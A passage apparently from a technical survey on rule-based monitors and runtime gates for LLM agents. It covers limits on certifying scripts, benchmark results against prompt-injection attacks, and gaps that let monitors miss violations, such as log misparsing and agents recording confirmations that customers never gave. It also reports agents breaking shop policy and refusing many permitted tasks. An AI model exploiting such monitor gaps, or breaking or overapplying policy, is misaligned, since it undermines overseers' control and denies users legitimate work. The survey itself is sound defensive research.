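This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the runs also varied for other reasons. On the travel tasks in the main experiment, the 7B gate blocked nothing, yet successful attacks still changed from 8 to 9 and completed tasks from 15 to 13. Some of the 5 and 22 cases may be the same kind of variation. Repeating the ungated runs and comparing them would show how many such differences to expect without a gate.

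### Approving a program before it runs

Agents also write scripts and ask to run them. A gate that checks only the request to run a script has to evaluate everything the script might do, which is a different task from evaluating one payment. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no system of checkable rules can do this completely.

In his model, a rulebook approves a program only on the basis of a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a computer can check in finite time. The search for a certificate may take any amount of time. The requirement is that the program never performs a forbidden operation, for example a payment. Violations are easy to confirm, because anyone can run the program until it pays. But no rulebook can approve all the safe programs and no unsafe ones:

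1. For any computation, write a script that carries it out and makes a payment if it ever finishes. The script is safe exactly if the computation never finishes.
2. Suppose a rulebook approved exactly the safe scripts. To find out whether a computation ever finishes, run it, and at the same time search for a certificate for its script. One of the two must eventually succeed.
3. This would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

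A short script can therefore be very hard to judge. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The script is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, he also constructs a safe program that it fails to approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the rulebook would have approved an unsafe program, so the search never succeeds and the program does nothing forbidden. It is only slightly longer than the program that checks the certificates.

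A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gate can run the script in a sandbox (an isolated environment) until the limit. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every script. A script could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so if the checker finished well before the limit, its prediction for that script would be wrong.

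These are worst cases. Pérez-Acle found that 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and that running them for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. Violations are rarely delayed in random programs, but an attacker who can influence what the assistant writes may delay one deliberately.

A firm can do without a verdict on every script if it has a checkable list that includes the scripts it needs and excludes all unsafe ones. It could approve only scripts that contain no payment call, though this would reject many harmless scripts. In Pérez-Acle's complete survey of very small programs, a list of this kind included 72% of the safe programs with three states and 47% of those with five.

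A runtime gate avoids the problem because it doesn't have to predict what a script will do. If the script runs in a sandbox whose only connection to the payment service goes through the gate, the gate can check each payment when the script attempts it. This works for the Goldbach script too, even though that script may never attempt a payment. The drawback is that the script has already started by the time the gate blocks a payment, so it may already have emailed the supplier to say that the money is on its way.

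## How well do rule-based monitors work on language-model agents?

Between late 2025 and October 2026, several teams tested monitors that check an agent's tool calls against explicit rules. These monitors give yes-or-no verdicts, whereas ProbGuard estimates the probability of a future violation. The teams' results range from 24% of unsafe runs detected to 100% conformance. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers recorded and counted, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

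### Recorded runs without approvals

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules in metric first-order temporal logic, which extends temporal logic with time limits and variables for data such as a payee. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. They checked the rules on existing recordings from AgentDojo, STAC (483 attacks in which harmless-looking tool calls lead up to a harmful one) and R-Judge (agent records labelled safe or unsafe).

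| Recorded runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo: 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo: 123 harmless runs of GPT-4o | 29.3% |
| STAC: 483 attacks | 71.8% |
| R-Judge: 301 unsafe records | 23.6% |
| R-Judge: 270 safe records | 16.3% |

Four monitoring programs, one of them formally verified, flagged the same 347 STAC attacks, so faulty monitoring software probably did not cause the misses.

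Many of the false alarms occur because AgentDojo's traces lack approvals, so the rules work no better than a list of forbidden tool names. On banking tasks, the rules flagged 97% of the successful attacks but also 79% of the harmless runs, because harmless banking tasks involve transfers too.

These approvals never happened, so a better log reader could not find them. Each AgentDojo run has a single user message, so the user can never approve what the agent proposes. In STAC, only 3 of the 483 attacks contain an approval before the harmful step. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. In 52.5% of these runs, the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

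None of the three attack collections includes timestamps either, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules such as "export data only if consent is less than 24 hours old". Those tests show that the rule language works, but not how often agents break such rules.

A rule that used the history in the trace was more precise than the general rule on moving money. It flagged a transfer only if the payee was missing from the account records the agent had already retrieved. On GPT-4o's banking runs, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24%, while the share of successful attacks flagged fell from 79% to 70%. The false-alarm figures come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs by various models, the rule removed 75 false alarms.

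The five general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and at that call in another 18%. In that 18%, only a gate, which checks each call before it runs, could block the final call in time.

### Checking each call as the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks rules while the model is generating a tool call. Its language has five main forms: *Before*, *After*, *Seq* (one call and later another), *Forall* and *Exists*. Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to the tools' database. The approval rule would look like this:

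Before(pay(invoice = i), True, approve(invoice = j), i == j)

It means that before any payment for invoice i, there must be an approval for the same invoice. "True" means that the rule has no exceptions. Agent-C enforces its rules in four steps:

1. The model writes a tool call.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula.
3. An automated solver checks whether any continuation of this trace could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the call would create a bad prefix.
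4. Agent-C discards such a call before the tool runs, and the model tries again. With open models, it can go back to the start of the call. With commercial models, it has to send the whole prompt again.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. They compared it with AgentSpec, which checks rules written as triggers and conditions, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the written policy. These are the results for the shop:

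| Agent | Safeguard | Runs that conform | Tasks completed in conforming runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

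On the airline tasks, completion also rose slightly for both commercial models, but Qwen3-32B completed slightly more tasks with AgentSpec than with Agent-C. In 17 further shop tasks, the customer asked for something the policy forbids. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed to the policy in only 24% of these runs and reached the forbidden goal in 29%. With Agent-C, it conformed in every run and never reached the forbidden goal. Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

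### What 100% conformance covers

The 100% result follows largely from Agent-C's design. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace conforms so far, it will still conform after any call Agent-C allows. The experiment mainly shows that agents can still complete tasks under this restriction.

The guarantee covers only Agent-C's formal rules, which concern tool calls. It doesn't cover the shop policy's instructions not to make up information or give subjective recommendations, because these concern what the agent writes to the customer.

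How well a rule-based monitor works also depends on what the trace records. The policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes an order. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the agent calls to record this confirmation in the trace. A trace can therefore conform to the policy even if the agent recorded a confirmation that the customer never gave.

Rules about later events are harder to guarantee because Agent-C, like Schneider's monitor, cannot make the agent take a missing step. If the agent stops while an *After* rule is still unmet, Agent-C ends the run with an error, and the theorem for complete runs excludes such cases.

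The 0% harm score adds little, because Kamath and colleagues count a run as harmful only if the agent both breaks the policy and reaches the forbidden goal. When every run follows the policy, the score must be zero, even if the agent causes harm that the rules don't cover.

Task completion is a more independent measure, because τ-bench checks the result itself. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in every run but still failed 20% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. Giving up and changing the wrong item both count as failures, so these figures do not measure how much damage the agent did.

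### Four gates for an airline

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without an error message.

The gates are short Python programs that read the proposed call and the current database. One checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, one checks baggage changes, one blocks changes to the number of passengers, and one blocks the agent from changing a record it has not read. The benchmark counts a task as successful if the final database is correct:

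| Agent | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The repetition makes the result for GPT-4o mini fairly convincing. For GPT-5.2, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

Reddy and colleagues also compared the blocked calls with the benchmark's reference solutions. They counted a block as correct if the reference solution also avoids the call:

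| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 100% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 100% |
| Read before writing | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 5% |

The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate is just as deterministic, but it was wrong 40 times out of 42, since a fixed program can consistently apply a misunderstanding of the policy.

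Blocking a forbidden call also doesn't ensure that the agent finds a permitted solution. In one task, the gates repeatedly stopped the agent, and it failed all five attempts. In τ²-bench's shop tasks, where the tools themselves reject most forbidden calls, adding gates lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 57.8%. The difference could be due to chance, although a bug in one gate also blocked some corrected calls.

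Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, so the gates may do worse on new ones. The improvement also depends on the choice of tasks, and was 30 percentage points instead of 12 on eight tasks selected for this kind of failure.

### Temporal contracts

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write rules as contracts. A contract has an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. For example, if the policy service supplies valid authorisation data, the agent must issue refunds only within the authorised limit. Both parts are formulas in temporal logic for finite traces, built from simple tests such as "the agent calls this tool" or "this amount is at most 42". The monitor updates the formulas after every event.

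The main live test used SOPBench, which gives an agent a written procedure in each of seven areas, such as banking and healthcare. Some tasks are permitted under the procedure and others are forbidden. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks per area:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
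| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The agent without a safeguard never saw the procedure, so the 32% does not measure disobedience. It is fairer to compare the contracts with putting the procedure in the prompt, which made the agent refuse many permitted tasks. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98%. But this agent completed only 68% of permitted tasks under the contracts.

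Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo's recordings from 22 models. Their contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% while wrongly blocking 0.8% of harmless runs. The 0.8% was measured on one benchmark and is not a guaranteed limit like E-valuator's. It is far below the 29.3% that Kekatos and colleagues found, largely because Xiao and colleagues took each task's legitimate recipients from the benchmark's reference solutions. A firm has no such solutions for its invoices, though a list of known suppliers might serve a similar purpose. The replay also doesn't show how agents react to a block, which Ray tested with reruns.

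The two teams' results on R-Judge differ just as much. The contracts caught 87% of unsafe records, whereas the five general rules caught 24%. Of the records the contracts flagged, 97% were unsafe. Xiao and colleagues derived their contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, which gives the contracts an advantage on that benchmark, so the result may not carry over to risks that nobody has listed.

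### Broken rules and missing rules

A monitor can miss a harmful run in two ways. It may fail to detect that the agent broke a rule, for instance because the log records an unapproved payment as approved. Better records help with this. The rules may also not cover the harm, as when the agent pays an approved invoice twice, and the monitor then needs another rule.

Kekatos and colleagues used a program that guesses what a tool does from keywords in its name. It was right for 47 of 54 tools that they also labelled by hand. With the hand-made labels, the rules flagged 79.9% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, up from 70.1% with the program's labels. These figures suggest that in roughly 10% of the attacks the agent broke a rule but the monitor missed it, and in roughly 20% the agent broke none of the five rules. The hand-made labels also raised the false-alarm rate from 29% to 44%.

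Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test on 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs in which an agent had violated the procedure. The contracts caught 75.1% of them. Supplying the true value of the most influential fact, whether the agent's main action had succeeded, raised this only to 75.4%. The researchers conclude that missing rules cause nearly all the remaining misses. In the live test, the same contracts stopped about 97% of the violations that occurred without a safeguard, so the choice of runs seems to affect the result strongly.

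The other two studies cannot separate the two problems. Agent-C's harm score excludes harms that no rule describes. Reddy and colleagues check the final database. This can reveal either kind of miss, but only if the damage shows up there, and it doesn't show which kind occurred.

An agent can also break rules without causing apparent harm. Xiao and colleagues checked τ²-bench runs against 37 policy rules and counted how often an agent completed a task correctly four times in a row without a violation. Claude 3.7 never did. In nearly all its successful runs, it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. Without that rule, its score was between 19% and 59%, depending on the area. A rule of little importance can therefore dominate a single conformance figure.

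### From a written policy to formal rules

Companies usually write their policies in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them into rules a monitor can check. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the shop's policy, the list of tools and a worked example, and had it write the rules. They then ran Qwen3-8B on the ordinary shop tasks with the generated rules. Conformance was 100% and the agent completed 42.1% of tasks, the same as with handwritten rules.

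This does not show that the two sets of rules are equivalent. For the tool that displays a customer's profile, the handwritten rule requires the customer to have identified themselves and the profile to be theirs. The generated version printed in the paper requires identification but does not check that the profile belongs to the customer who was identified. Kamath and colleagues call both versions correct, and ordinary tasks would rarely expose the difference.

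In Xiao and colleagues' system, a language model first drafts a formula with placeholders, and a conventional program replaces these with tests from a fixed list. The system then translates the formula back into ordinary language so that a person can compare it with the policy. Another program looks for contracts that contradict each other, meaning that no run could satisfy both, but it can't detect a rule that is consistent and wrong. Xiao and colleagues leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

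Even a correct formula can fail if the program misreads the log. Kekatos and colleagues' first version treated any tool name containing "ack" as an acknowledgement, and therefore as an approval. "Slack" contains those letters, so inviting a user to Slack counted as approving whatever came next. After they corrected this, the monitor flagged 64% of successful attacks on the Slack tasks, up from 40%. Checking a translation therefore requires runs with known answers, including runs that break each rule.

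### Which of the six rules can these systems express?

The four systems differ most on rules about what happens after a payment:

| Rule | Kekatos and colleagues | Agent-C | Reddy and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes | Yes, if a tool call or the database records the approval | Yes, if the database records the approval | Yes, with stored values to link each payment to its approval |
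| Confirmation | At the end of the run, if the log marks it | Only that the agent later asks for the status | No | At the end of the session |
| Deadline | Yes, in clock time | No | No | Yes, counted in the agent's actions |

Agent-C cannot fully express the confirmation rule because its *After* rules cannot refer to the results of future calls. It can require the assistant to ask whether the payment went through, but it cannot require the service to confirm that it did. Xiao and colleagues' monitor keeps an unmet "eventually" rule open, reminds the agent of it at the end of the session, and reports a violation if the rule is still unmet.

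All four systems can check the address in the privacy rule, but recognising personal data in free text requires a judge. Kekatos and colleagues estimate that about 29% of STAC's attacks depend on the meaning of text, which their rules do not assess. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each policy clause into parts about location, timing and the meaning of text, and gives each part its own monitor. In three simulated domains, including medical evacuation, the combined monitors stopped every attack with no observed false alarms, while any one or two of them missed a substantial share of attacks. The researchers defined the violations in these scenarios themselves, and the result depends on the monitors covering every tool and receiving genuine evidence.

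None of these systems can express the isolation or rate rule, because each of them judges one run at a time.
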